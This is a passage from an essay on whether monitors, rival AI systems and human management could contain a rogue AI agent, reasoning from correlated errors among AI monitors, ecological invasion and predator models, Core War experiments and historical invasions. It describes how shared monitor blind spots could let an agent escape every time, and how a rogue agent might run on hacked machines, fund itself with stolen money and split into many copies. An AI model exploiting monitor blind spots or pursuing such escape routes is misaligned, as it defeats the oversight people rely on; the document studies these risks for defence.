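A shared blind spot of this size is realistic. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave 1,000 questions to nine models from seven developers. Each question asked whether one statement followed from another, and the most common answer among 100 people counted as correct. Individually, the models were wrong 28 to 36 percent of the time. If their errors were independent, all nine should have been wrong together on fewer than one question, but they were all wrong on 51. Some of those questions may have been ambiguous, since the set deliberately included many on which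 people disagreed. But Kohli found that shared difficulty, measured by human disagreement, explained only a small part of the gap.

Statisticians summarize this kind of overlap as an effective number of independent voters. For n voters whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). Kohli's nine models had a correlation of 0.39, so they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise the number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

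Buying monitors from different companies helps only partly, because their models tend to make similar errors. *Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of 17 models that handle images and text, found that errors correlated at 0.67 within a family of related models and 0.53 across families. Together, the 17 models were worth fewer than three independent voters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts on 568 questions about future events by older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their errors correlated at 0.77 on average, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Shared training data is a likely cause, but neither study proves it.

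More capable models do not solve the problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models and found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues saw the same trend. On one set of multiple-choice questions in the 2025 study, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing.

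It seems to have continued. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent models would. By the formula above, the three were worth about 1.4 independent voters. These models make fewer mistakes than older ones, so a defense built on them would still be better overall, but it would gain little from having three.

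Whether different models all fail on the same problem depends heavily on the type of task. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), 67 models from 21 providers worked on 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed on the same 17. Chen also compared 52 models on 130 multiple-choice science questions and found none that every model got wrong. When Chen removed the answer options from a set of those questions, all the models failed on 10 of 79. Options give a model that doesn't know the answer a chance to guess right. A monitor that answers only "safe" or "unsafe" can also guess right, but one that has to work out what a rogue agent is planning has no options to choose from.

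Chen also proved that two groups of models can have identical pairwise correlations but fail all together at very different rates. So the effective number of voters is a useful warning, but anyone relying on a group of monitors would have to measure directly how often they all miss at once.

All of these experiments measured unintentional mistakes on test questions, and none involved an agent trying to get past a monitor, so their results are probably optimistic. In the table, a 5 percent blind spot means 5 percent of rogue agents escape by luck, but an agent that found the blind spot could use it every time.

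### Defenders can differ by design

A body can't choose which receptors it makes, and nobody can inspect a T cell to learn what it will attack next year. People can, at least in part, choose what AI defenders respond to and inspect them to predict what they will do, which is the best reply to the argument from shared errors.

Developers can look for models that make different errors. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of the most capable models and those of small open models. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of voters from 1.9 to 3.8, but it did not always make the group more accurate. On one test, a majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5 percent of the time, while GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3 percent without the other models. On a second test, built from data for safety training, the larger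 group did better, at 71.3 percent against 68.

Majority voting is also the wrong rule for some defenses. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent. A defense could therefore investigate whenever any monitor raises an alarm, though this would produce more false alarms. If 15 monitors each wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless agents and their errors were independent, together they would flag 14 percent. This rule therefore makes sense only if the response to an alarm is mild.

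Giving monitors different things to look at may matter more than using different models. Ten models that read the same log will probably miss whatever the log leaves out, which is another reason to seek a second signal from outside the monitoring system. Spiro's comparison suggests that people's errors are much less alike than AI models' errors, which is a reason to keep some people in the defense even if they are slower and less accurate.

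Developers can also test defenders before trusting them. They can plant agents that misbehave in known ways, count how often all the monitors miss the same agent, and add a monitor designed to catch what the others miss. They can also copy a suspicious model, rerun it from the same starting point with one detail changed, and examine its internal calculations. Doctors can't test a patient's immune system in these ways before an infection.

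These tests find only the blind spots that somebody thinks to look for, and an agent that recognizes a test may behave differently. Variety among monitors also costs money, and each company has a reason to buy whichever monitor scores best by itself. If most of them choose the same one, they end up with a shared weakness that no single company intended.

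## Do predators and competitors keep a newcomer in check?

A forest can contain thousands of species without anyone having to supply them. A newcomer meets many of them at once, including animals that eat it and species that compete with it for food, light or space. The ecological analogy predicts that a rogue agent would face similar opposition in a world full of rival AI systems. Ecologists have tested the ecological side of this analogy with equations, field surveys and deliberate releases of predators, and have found that resident species often keep a newcomer scarce but seldom eliminate it.

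### Why predators leave some prey alive

In the mid-1920s the American scientist Alfred Lotka and the Italian mathematician Vito Volterra independently published the simplest model of a predator and its prey. Volterra wanted to explain why predatory fish made up a larger share of Adriatic catches during the First World War, when people fished much less. If x is the number of prey and y the number of predators, they change over time at these rates:

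- dx/dt = ax − bxy
- dy/dt = cxy − my

Here a is the prey's growth rate without predators, and b is the share of the prey that one predator catches in a given time. The number c measures how much each prey animal adds to the predators' growth, and m is the predators' death rate.

Both populations hold steady when both rates are zero. The prey's rate is zero when y = a/b, and the predators' rate is zero when x = m/c. Suppose the rabbit population would grow by 50 percent a month without foxes, each fox catches 1 percent of the rabbits a month, it takes ten rabbits to produce a new fox, and 20 percent of foxes die each month. Then a = 0.5, b = 0.01, c = 0.001 and m = 0.2, and the populations hold steady at 50 foxes and 200 rabbits.

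The number of rabbits at this balance depends only on the foxes' needs. If the rabbits bred twice as fast, there would be 100 foxes and still 200 rabbits. With fewer than 200 rabbits, the foxes would catch too little to replace themselves, so their numbers would fall and the rabbits could recover. In the model, the two populations usually circle around the balance instead of settling on it, and neither ever reaches zero. Real rabbits can die out by chance when only a few are left at the bottom of a cycle, but the foxes' dependence on them makes this less likely.

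Defenders that live off their prey would have the same weakness. Suppose a government paid private AI agents a bounty for each rogue copy they shut down. When copies became rare, the hunters would spend more time on each one and earn less, so they would move to other work and leave some copies running. This would count as containment, and the remaining copies might do little harm, but unlike rabbits, they could use the quiet period to prepare.

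The result changes if the number of predators is fixed instead of depending on how much prey they catch. The prey's rate becomes (a − by)x, which is negative whenever y is greater than a/b. If somebody fed 60 foxes regardless of how many rabbits they caught, the rabbits would decline by about 10 percent a month until none were left. Something like this happens in nature when a predator eats several kinds of prey, since the common ones can support it while it finishes off a rare one. AI defenders on a fixed budget could therefore eliminate a rogue agent where defenders paid per catch could not, but somebody would have to keep funding them when there was almost nothing left to find.

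### When a rare newcomer can get in

Most rival AI systems would compete with a rogue agent rather than hunt it, so the relevant question is whether competitors can keep a newcomer out.

Ecologists extended Lotka and Volterra's approach to this case. Suppose a habitat could support K newcomers if they had it to themselves, and already has N₁ individuals of one resident species, N₂ of another, and so on. Let α₁ be the effect of one individual of the first species on the newcomer, measured against the effect of one more newcomer, so that α₁ = 1 means they need exactly the same things. While the newcomer is rare, its growth per individual is r(1 − (α₁N₁ + α₂N₂ + …)/K), where r is its growth rate in an empty habitat. It can therefore invade if

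α₁N₁ + α₂N₂ + … < K

*A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence* (Clark, Shoemaker and colleagues, 2025) defines a species' invasion growth rate as its growth rate when it is rare among settled resident species. If this rate is positive, the species can increase from low numbers.

Suppose a habitat holds 1,000 individuals of one resident species and could instead support 900 newcomers. If the two species need the same things, the newcomer fails, because 1,000 is more than 900. If their needs overlap by only 0.8, the newcomer gets in, because the 1,000 residents then compete like 800 newcomers, and 800 is less than 900. A newcomer with the same needs could also get in if it were efficient enough for the habitat to support 1,100 newcomers. It would then replace the resident completely, which ecologists call competitive exclusion.

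A rogue agent could meet this condition without being better than its rivals at anything they do. Law-abiding AI systems compete for paying customers and rented processors. An agent that ran on hacked home computers and paid its expenses with stolen money would use resources its rivals didn't want or weren't allowed to take, so their competition would hardly affect it. Security companies and police would have to stop it, as they do now.

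Competitors do not reliably keep newcomers out in the laboratory either. For the 2024 paper *Characterizing a stable five-species microbial community*, researchers added a small number of each of five bacterial species to every combination of the others. The rare species became more common in 71 of 75 cases, whether it faced one resident species or several. But the researchers had chosen species that live together stably, so each should be able to recover when rare. Bacteria picked at random would probably have failed more often.

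The invasion growth rate also has limits as a forecast. *Quantifying invasibility* (Pande, Tsubery and Shnerb, 2022) showed that a species' average growth when rare can rise while its chance of establishing itself falls. The average doesn't show how much growth varies, and a few bad seasons can wipe out a small population that would have done well over a century. Clark and colleagues add that species may fail to coexist even if each can grow when rare, especially when there are many species.

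Another result they review counts against a lasting balance among AI systems. In a large class of models, the number of species that can coexist steadily is no greater than the number of independent factors that limit their growth, such as light, nitrogen or a predator. AI systems that all depend on the same chips, electricity and money would have few such factors, so the models would predict only a few winners. Changing conditions can let more species coexist, because some do better in good years and others in bad ones. AI companies may also specialize, with one selling medical advice and another writing software, though a general-purpose model can enter both markets.

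### Do diverse communities resist invaders?

The British ecologist Charles Elton argued in *The Ecology of Invasions by Animals and Plants* (1958) that simple communities are easier to invade than rich ones. He pointed to small islands, crop fields and orchards, which have few species and frequent pest problems. Ecologists now call the ability of resident species to hold back newcomers biotic resistance.

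Jonathan Levine, Peter Adler and Stephanie Yelenik combined the results of experiments on invading plants in *A meta-analysis of biotic resistance to exotic plant invasions* (2004). Competing plants, plant-eating animals and a greater variety of resident species all substantially reduced how well invaders established and grew. But the researchers found little evidence that residents repelled invasions completely, and concluded that residents mostly limit how common an invader becomes after it has settled in.

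Field surveys seemed at first to contradict even this. *The invasion paradox* (Jason Fridley and colleagues, 2007) reported that small plots with more native species tend to have fewer foreign ones, while large regions with more native species tend to have more, probably because warm, fertile, varied regions suit both. Evelyn Beaury and colleagues (2020) analyzed 24,456 records of plant communities across the United States and found fewer foreign plants where native variety was greater, in every type of community they examined, although the strength of the effect varied.

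Resistance to an invader also depends on whether the residents eat it or only compete with it. Karen Alofs and Donald Jackson (2014) combined studies of lakes and rivers and found that resistance there came mainly from animals that ate the invaders, and that competition contributed little.

Elton was therefore partly right, and the evidence modestly supports the ecological analogy. A variety of AI systems might slow a rogue agent and keep its share of the world's computers small, and systems that hunt the agent would probably do more than systems that only compete with it. The paradox that Fridley and colleagues described may also apply, because a country with a large and varied digital economy would offer a rogue agent more servers, accounts and money.

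### Enemies that people brought in

The strongest successes against invaders came from enemies that people chose and released. The cottony cushion scale, a sap-sucking insect from Australia, reached California around 1868 and had nearly ruined the state's orange groves by the late 1880s. Local predators had not stopped it in 20 years. In 1888 the entomologist Albert Koebele went to Australia to look for its natural enemies and sent back a few hundred vedalia beetles, small ladybirds that eat little besides the scale. Growers carried the beetles from grove to grove, and within about a year the scale was no longer a serious pest.

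The beetles held the scale at a low level, as Lotka and Volterra's equations suggest, but did not eliminate it. They had to stay in the groves to keep it low. When growers began spraying the insecticide DDT in the 1940s, it killed the beetles and the scale came back.

A wasp did the same for cassava, a root crop that feeds hundreds of millions of people in Africa. The cassava mealybug arrived from South America in the early 1970s and destroyed most of the harvest in some areas. A team led by the Swiss entomologist Hans Herren found a Paraguayan wasp that lays its eggs in the mealybug, tested it in quarantine, and began releasing it in Nigeria in 1981. The wasp spread across most of Africa's cassava-growing region, and the mealybug became a minor problem in most fields.

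Most attempts do much worse than these famous cases. Matthew Cock and colleagues (2016) reviewed more than 6,000 releases of insects to control insect pests. The introduced insect established itself in about a third of the releases and controlled the pest satisfactorily in only about a tenth. Many releases targeted the same pests, so the share of pests eventually controlled was higher, at nearly 30 percent.

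Both successes depended on somebody outside the ecosystem who identified the problem, searched for a specialist enemy and checked that it would not attack other species. They are much better evidence for deliberate defense than for waiting for a balance to appear. The damage a pest did in the meantime was also recoverable, because growers could replant orange trees.

### Recovering quickly and surviving at all

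A community that deals well with small invasions may still collapse under a large one. In *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, Holling (1973) distinguished stability from resilience, which others had treated as one property. Stability is a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, and a more stable system returns faster and fluctuates less. Resilience is its ability to absorb change and persist with the same relationships among its parts.

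Holling's best-known example is the spruce budworm, a caterpillar of eastern Canadian forests. It is rare for decades, then its numbers explode and it kills most of the mature balsam fir. The forest is very unstable but also resilient, because the fir crowds out spruce and birch between outbreaks, and each outbreak gives them room to recover. Without outbreaks, the forest would be more stable but would probably lose some of its tree species.

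Writers later used "resilience" for both properties. In a chapter of the National Academy of Engineering's *Engineering Within Ecological Constraints* (1996), Holling distinguishes engineering resilience, or how fast a system recovers, from ecological resilience, or how large a disturbance it can take before it turns into a different kind of system.

A company that shuts down hundreds of misbehaving agents a year, each within minutes, has shown that its network is stable. Its record is much weaker evidence that the network is resilient, because perhaps none of those agents came near the point where the network could no longer recover. Holling's definition of resilience also sets a lower standard than most people would accept for themselves, since a forest can be resilient even though individual balsam firs die in an outbreak.

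### Larger communities can be easier to upset

Robert May showed mathematically that randomly assembled communities become less stable as they gain species and links among them. Many ecologists had assumed the opposite, because they expected other species to adjust to a disturbance. Mark Gardner and Ross Ashby had already simulated networks of 4, 7 and 10 variables and found that they suddenly became unstable as the number of links grew. May (1972), in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?*, derived where this change happens in large networks.

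In his model, S is the number of species and C, the connectance, is the chance that one species directly affects another. The strength of each effect is a random number that averages zero and has a standard deviation of σ. Left alone, each species returns to its usual numbers at a rate of 1. A large community is then almost certainly stable if

σ√(SC) < 1

and almost certainly unstable if the left side is greater than 1. With 100 species and a connectance of 0.1, √(SC) is about 3.2, so σ has to be below about 0.32. With 1,000 species and the same connectance, √(SC) is 10 and σ has to be below 0.1.

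The product SC is roughly the number of other species that affect each species, which is 10 in the first case and 100 in the second. If each agent in a network of a million AI agents dealt with only ten others, the network would be no harder to keep stable than the community of 100 species. Linking every agent to thousands of others would make the network much harder to keep stable.

Instability in May's sense means only that a small disturbance grows instead of fading. The community might then lose a few species and settle down, or its populations might rise and fall for a long time.

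The result also depends on how pairs of species affect each other. *Stability of Ecological Systems* (2023) gives a version of the criterion, σ√(SC)(1 + ρ) < 1, in which ρ is the correlation between two species' effects on each other. It is negative if one species tends to gain where the other loses, and positive if both tend to gain or both tend to lose. The table gives the value σ must stay below.

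| Community (C = 0.1) | Opposite effects (ρ = −0.5) | Unrelated effects (ρ = 0) | Similar effects (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 species | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 species | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

Predators and prey have opposite effects on each other, which damps disturbances. If rabbits increase, foxes increase too and bring the rabbits down. Competition amplifies disturbances, because a species that gains ground weakens its rival and so gains more. In *Stability Criteria for Complex Ecosystems* (2011), Stefano Allesina and Si Tang calculated when communities become unstable if each pair of species has a 10% chance of interacting and interaction strengths have a standard deviation of 0.5. A random community becomes unstable at 40 species, and one made of predators and prey at 304. This is another reason to expect more from AI systems that hunt rogue agents than from those that only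 compete with them.

Real ecosystems do not follow May's simple rule. Jacquet and colleagues (2016) examined 116 food webs from around the world and found no relationship between their complexity and their stability. This was partly because most links were weak and the effects of predators and prey on each other were correlated. May had expected something like this, and *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) quotes his call to study "the devious strategies of nature which make for stability in enduring natural systems".

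Those strategies may partly result from selection. Communities whose links made them unstable have already lost species and changed, so the ones ecologists can study are the survivors. A network of AI agents that companies have connected in the last few years has not gone through this process, and May's random community may describe it better than a rainforest does. But engineers have the advantage of being able to record which agents affect which others. *Will a Large Complex System be Stable? Revisited* (2026) describes methods for testing whether a particular network is stable from its actual links, without assuming they are random.

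### Programs that evolved to compete

Around 1990 the American ecologist Thomas Ray built a digital world called Tierra to see whether evolution would work on computer programs. He described it in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991). Ray wrote one program of 80 instructions that copied itself, put it in a shared block of memory and let random errors alter the copies. The programs competed for memory and processor time. When memory filled up, a routine called the reaper deleted programs, starting mostly with the oldest and those that made the most errors.

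Parasites soon appeared. One of them had only 45 instructions and could not copy itself, so it ran the copying code of a neighboring program instead. It spread quickly because it was short, but it needed its hosts and so could not replace them. Then hosts of 79 instructions evolved that were immune to it, and a parasite of 51 instructions evolved that got around the immunity. Later some hosts began capturing the processor time of parasites that ran their code and using it to copy themselves, which drove the parasites out.

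Tierra is the best digital evidence that defenses can arise without a designer. Ray planned neither the parasites nor the resistance. But he wrote the rules that kept any program from taking over, including a reaper that no program could switch off. The parasites also could not survive alone. A rogue agent would be similarly dependent if it ran only on other people's servers, but not if it had its own machines.

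Language models can now generate the new programs that random errors produced for Ray. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used one to write programs for Core War, a 1984 game in which programs called warriors share a small simulated memory, usually of 8,000 cells. A warrior wins by making its opponents crash, for instance by writing an invalid instruction where they are about to run. Some warriors scatter such instructions across the memory, while others search for enemies or copy themselves to many places. The title refers to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

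Kumar and colleagues first had GPT-4.1 mini evolve a separate warrior against each of 294 that people had written. Together, the evolved warriors beat 89 percent of the human ones. A warrior that the model wrote without any evolution beat 1.7 percent on average. So a newcomer that can study a resident in advance can usually find a way to beat it. But each evolved warrior, on average, beat or tied only 28 percent of all the human warriors.

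In a second experiment, each new warrior had to do well against a growing set of winners from earlier rounds. The researchers repeated the process from 96 starting points. Over the rounds, the warriors got better at beating human-written programs they had never faced, and one of the best warriors the researchers show beat 80 percent of them. Warriors from different starting points also came to behave more alike, although their code did not become more similar. This convergence in behavior was weak and showed up only in the average over many runs.

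The results bear on whether rivals will balance one another. Warriors can form cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and these cycles can stop any one of them from dominating. Such cycles became 77 percent less common when warriors trained against ten earlier opponents instead of just the latest one. If AI systems learn from a long record of past conflicts, there may be fewer cycles to keep any one system from dominating. If the systems also converge on similar behavior, they are more likely to share a weakness, even when different companies wrote their code.

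In both experiments the older warriors did not change, so the human-written programs could not respond. Kumar and colleagues suggest letting many programs adapt at once, which would be a much better test of whether residents can hold off a newcomer. The most successful warriors split into many processes, which helped them because an opponent had to stop every one. A rogue agent with many copies would have the same advantage.

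### Releasing software against a rogue AI

The vermin and hunters in Vermeer's RAND paper are an attempt at biological control for software. Geist first imagined digital vermin as artificial organisms, much like Ray's, that "went feral" and escaped from a simulation into real computers. The vermin would use up processors until a rogue AI could no longer grow, which would add to the left side of the invasion condition.

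The vermin would waste everyone's processor time, including that of hospitals and the people fighting the rogue AI. Vermeer is also unsure that they could beat the rogue AI, which might have secured its machines against them or might adapt faster than they could. The specialist wasp is a better model because it leaves other insects alone.

AI systems that hunt rogue AIs would run on dedicated data centers, so their numbers would not fall as their prey became rare. In the Lotka-Volterra model, by contrast, predators decline when prey is scarce.

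Vermeer would combine the tools, sending hunters first and then cutting internet connections so that surviving copies could not spread or coordinate. He still doubts that a single country acting at short notice could succeed, and recommends that governments plan joint responses before a crisis. Koebele and Herren had months or years to find and test a natural enemy while the pest spread. A government facing a rogue AI might have only days, so it would have to do this work beforehand, against an AI that did not exist yet.

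Governments would also need to know when the danger was rising. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of AI risk from ecologists' models of populations and ecosystems. The paper offers them as illustrations of a method. It is a starting point for measurement and does not show that such indicators would give a warning in time.

The invasion condition suggests how such an indicator could work. Testers could release a harmless self-copying agent on a closed network that imitated the real one, with the usual monitors and rival agents running, and count its copies. If a handful of copies grew in number, the network would be open to invasion. Repeating the test with each new generation of models would show whether defenses were keeping up, at least against agents like the one the testers wrote.

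### Where people might stand

Even if strong AI systems did hold one another in check, that balance would not protect any particular weaker species, and people might be one. Kim Berger, Eric Gese and Joel Berger (2008) found that about four times as many pronghorn fawns survived in parts of Wyoming that wolves used. The wolves killed or drove away coyotes, which eat fawns. The pronghorn benefited only because the wolves took little interest in their young. If the wolves had preferred fawns, the same competition between the two predators would have harmed the pronghorn.

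*Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, a 2023 opinion article in *Scientific American*, applies this reasoning to AI. It imagines two countries run by AI systems, where people no longer contribute much to the economy. One spends its resources on keeping its people happy. The other spends less on people and more on growth and technology, so it becomes stronger. It may take over the first country, and it might eventually get rid of its own people too. The competition that limits what each AI can do also puts the one that spends more on its people at a disadvantage.

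The same article gives a reason for hope, which is that new forms of life rarely eliminate all the old ones. Bacteria still thrive long after animals evolved, and some live inside animals. Machines don't need oxygen and food as people do, so there might be room for both. But bacteria are a favorable example, because they are tiny and numerous and live on things that animals don't use. People need land, water and electricity, and data centers already compete for all three. Most people would also consider surviving in a leftover niche a poor outcome.

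A better reply is that people are still closer to the orange growers than to the pronghorn. An orange tree can't fight or flee, and a contest between a beetle and a scale insect would normally do nothing for it. The trees survived because the growers wanted them to. The growers chose the beetle, released it, and could stop spraying when the spray killed it. People and their governments still own the chips and power stations, decide which AI systems run, and can write rules that favor systems that protect human interests. Under those conditions rivalry helps, because an AI system that tried to escape control would face others whose owners stood to lose from its escape.

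This seems to be the best answer available, but it replaces the balance of nature with human management and depends on people keeping control. Competition makes that harder, since a company that checks every decision its AI systems make will be slower than one that doesn't. The *Scientific American* article recommends that people stay economically useful, so that a country or company that neglected them would be worse off. Strong rivals would then have their own reason to look after people, as a farmer looks after bees, for as long as human work remains valuable.

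## When has a single newcomer destroyed a whole community?

Resident species usually limit a newcomer, but a few newcomers have destroyed much of the community they entered. The best-studied cases are a snake, a fungus, a fish and a snail that people carried to new places in the twentieth century.

### A snake on Guam

The brown tree snake climbs trees and hunts at night. It is native to northern Australia, New Guinea and some nearby islands. In the 1940s it reached Guam, a Pacific island of 541 square kilometers, probably in a ship's cargo. According to *Behavioral differences following ingestion of large meals*, a very small number of founders multiplied to densities of more than 50 snakes per hectare, which is more than one in an area the size of a tennis court.

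Guam's birds had no experience of a snake that raided nests at night, and they disappeared as it spread across the island. In *Extinction of an Island Forest Avifauna by an Introduced Snake*, Savidge (1987) reported that snakes heavily attacked birds used as trap bait in areas where native birds had declined, but rarely or never did so where bird numbers were stable.

Estimates of the bird losses differ. Future Earth's *Invasive snake has impacts that cascade through forests on Guam* (2017) puts them at 10 of the 12 native forest species. USDA APHIS's *NWRC Research Areas* lists three survivors, including a crow on the verge of extinction. BirdLife International's *Invasive alien species have been implicated in nearly half* counts 12 native species lost and eight more in steep decline. Its count is probably higher because it includes birds that live outside forests. The Guam flycatcher is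 extinct, but the Guam rail survives because biologists bred the last birds in captivity.

About 1,500 Micronesian starlings, one of the remaining species, live on the island. Most live on and around an air force base where people trap snakes, and the birds nest in streetlamp posts and metal typhoon shutters. Even so, 75 to 95 percent of the young die within weeks of leaving the nest, mainly because of snakes and cats, according to *Gape-limited invasive predator frequently kills avian prey*.

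The snakes did not starve when birds became rare, because they also eat lizards and small mammals. Savidge concluded that abundant small reptiles kept snake numbers high while the snakes wiped out the birds. The loss of birds also affects plants. In Guam's limestone forest, birds are the main seed dispersers for around 70 percent of native tree species, according to *Effects of an invasive predator cascade to plants via mutualism disruption*.

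### A fungus that kills frogs

Two species of fungus cause chytridiomycosis, a skin disease of amphibians. Frogs absorb water and salts through their skin, and a severe infection disrupts that absorption until the heart stops. The fungi probably came from Asia, and trade helped them spread.

In *Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity*, Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues (2019) estimated that a fungal disease had contributed to the decline of at least 501 species, or 6.5 percent of known amphibian species. They classed 90 of these as extinct or presumed extinct in the wild, and another 124 had lost more than 90 percent of their numbers. Only 12 percent of the 501 showed signs of recovery. Some sites lost many species at once, including a Peruvian valley where 19 of 55 frog species disappeared after the outbreak, according to *Epizootic to enzootic transition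 of a fungal disease in tropical Andean frogs*.

The declines peaked in the 1980s, but scientists did not identify the fungus until 1998. Frogs were vanishing from undisturbed forests, and some researchers suspected natural population swings. Most of the evidence that the fungus was responsible is therefore retrospective, which led to a dispute over the count.

Lambert and Womack (2020), with a dozen colleagues, tried to reproduce the strength-of-evidence rating that Scheele and colleagues had given each species. More than half of the ratings changed, and many fell from "multiple lines of evidence" to expert opinion alone. Lambert and Womack accepted that the fungus had done great harm, but thought the evidence was insufficient for most of the 501 species. Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues (2020) replied that their published table held only part of the evidence, as they had also drawn on 454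 references and specialists who knew the species. They pointed out that their critics' method cast doubt on some of the best-documented collapses.

The reply explains why the ratings differ, but it doesn't let an outsider check them. The figure of 501 is best read as an expert estimate of how many species declined partly because of the fungus. Some of the 90 may still exist. A survey of Brazilian streams, *Simultaneous Detection of Missing Amphibians and Their Fungal Pathogen*, found DNA from a frog that nobody had seen for over 40 years.

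Newer evidence supports the view that the fungus caused the crash at one disputed site. Boyette, Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Detection Lag in a Cryptic Panzootic*, tested 327 museum frogs from a Brazilian research station where several species had crashed around 1979. They found no infection in frogs collected before the crash and widespread infection in those collected soon after. Nobody collected frogs there between 1978 and 1982, so the exact order of events is still uncertain.

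### A fish in Lake Victoria

Lake Victoria, in East Africa, had about 500 species of cichlids, mostly small fish that had evolved there within 15,000 years. In 1954 somebody secretly released Nile perch, a large predator, after catches of native food fish had declined. Little seemed to happen for 25 years. Then the perch population exploded, and about 200 cichlid species vanished during the 1980s.

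Many researchers looked for what triggered the boom. Downing, Galic and colleagues (2013) showed in *Was Lates Late?* that steady growth was enough to explain it. They assumed that the population started with four young perch, that it could grow by a factor of e^0.73 a year, doubling about every 11 months, and that the lake could support 963,200 tonnes of perch. After 20 years the population would weigh roughly 850 tonnes, less than 0.1 percent of capacity, and fishermen could easily overlook it. In the model, it reaches 5 percent of capacity after 25 years, when the real boom began, and 95 percent about eight years later.

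The perch may not have started the cichlids' decline, however. Ngoepe, Merz and colleagues (2024), in *Testing alternative hypotheses for the decline of cichlid fish in Lake Victoria*, counted fossil fish teeth in two mud cores from one gulf. Near the shore, the main group of cichlids began to decline around 1954. Farther out, it had been declining since the early 1800s. Perch became common in that gulf only in 1982 and 1983. Ngoepe and colleagues think nutrient pollution and fishing started the decline and the perch may have sped up the collapse.

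Genetic evidence is more consistent with the perch as the cause. *Severe Bottleneck Impacted the Genomic Structure of Egg-Eating Cichlids in Lake Victoria* found signs that the populations of four species shrank sharply in the 1970s and 1980s and recovered over the next two decades. Both findings could be right, because the teeth track the abundance of whole groups of fish and can't show when each species died out. An already weakened community may have lost most of its species to the perch. The perch is therefore a less clear example than the snake.

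### The defender that became the destroyer

In 1974 people released the predatory rosy wolfsnail on Tahiti to control the giant African snail, a crop pest, and in 1977 they released it on neighboring Moorea. They did not monitor either release, and the first survey, in 1980, found that the wolfsnail had already spread.

*Extinction accounts* (Gerlach, 2026) reports that the wolfsnail failed to control the pest but soon reached the native *Partula* tree snails, which have no known natural predators and produce few young. The wolfsnail eats most kinds of snail and follows their slime trails, even several meters up a tree. Gerlach calculated that wolfsnails on the island of Raiatea could eat about 45,000 tree snails per hectare a year. The densest recorded population there was about 37,000 per hectare, so tree-dwelling species could disappear in less than a year. At least 75 percent of the tree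 snail species in the Society Islands, which include Tahiti, disappeared from the wild within about a decade.

The beetle that saved California's orange groves ate little besides its target, but a wolfsnail attacks anything that resembles its target. An AI defender might do the same if its makers described rogue agents too broadly. Such attacks resemble an autoimmune failure, and a defender that can reproduce also can't simply be switched off.

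Some tree snails survived on high peaks, in treetops, or in small scattered groups. Since 2004, searchers have found eight species in 35 valleys on Tahiti and three in 11 valleys on Moorea. The wolfsnails have become much less common, and biologists have begun returning captive-bred tree snails to the wild. One species that is back in the wild descends from only four snails.

### When microbes filled the air with oxygen

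Two much older cases involve larger losses and less certain evidence. Cyanobacteria are microbes that use sunlight to split water and release oxygen as waste. About 2.4 billion years ago, oxygen began to build up in the atmosphere, in what geologists call the Great Oxidation. Oxygen damages cells that have no defenses against it, and most life at the time had probably evolved without any. Lynn Margulis and Dorion Sagan called the result an "oxygen holocaust" in *Microcosmos* (1986).

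Nobody can count the kinds of microbes that died out, because microbes of that age left few fossils that scientists can tell apart. The change also took millions of years, which gave many microbes time to evolve defenses or retreat to places without oxygen. Descendants of those that retreated still live in mud, deep rock and animals' guts.

Researchers also disagree about when the cyanobacteria appeared. Robert Kopp and colleagues (2005) argued that they evolved shortly before the Great Oxidation, and that their oxygen set off a global ice age by destroying the methane that had kept the planet warm. Others think cyanobacteria existed for hundreds of millions of years before they changed the atmosphere, because iron and volcanic gases absorbed their oxygen until they produced more than those could take up.

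### When people reached new continents

Between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, at least 97 of some 150 genera (groups of closely related species) of large land animals died out, according to a 2004 review by Anthony Barnosky and colleagues. The losses included mammoths, giant ground sloths and, in Australia, marsupials the size of a rhinoceros. Africa lost a much smaller share than Australia or the Americas.

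The pattern of losses fits the arrival of people. African animals had evolved alongside human hunters, while animals elsewhere met skilled hunters for the first time. But the climate was also changing, especially in the north. Christopher Sandom and colleagues (2014) found that the worldwide pattern followed human history more closely than climate. Mathew Stewart and colleagues (2021) found that large animals in North America declined with changes in temperature, not with human population growth.

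On islands, the effects of people are easier to separate from those of climate. People settled New Zealand around 1300, when the climate was fairly stable. All nine species of moa, large flightless birds, died out within roughly 150 years, although the human population was probably only a few thousand. People probably caused most of the extinctions on islands, while climate probably contributed to those in North America.

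The human case is the closest of the six to a rogue AI, because people's main advantage was intelligence. Unlike a snake, people could invent new weapons and hunting methods within a generation, while their prey needed many generations to adapt.

### What the destroyed communities had in common

In most of these cases, the victims had no history with anything like the invader, and comparisons with other places suggest that this matters a great deal. Scheele and colleagues found no reported declines from the frog fungus in Asia, its probable home, although researchers know less about amphibians there. Boyette and colleagues describe a strain that does little harm to Brazilian frogs but devastated frogs new to it in laboratory tests. Nile perch are scarce in Lakes Chad, Turkana and Albert, where they are native.

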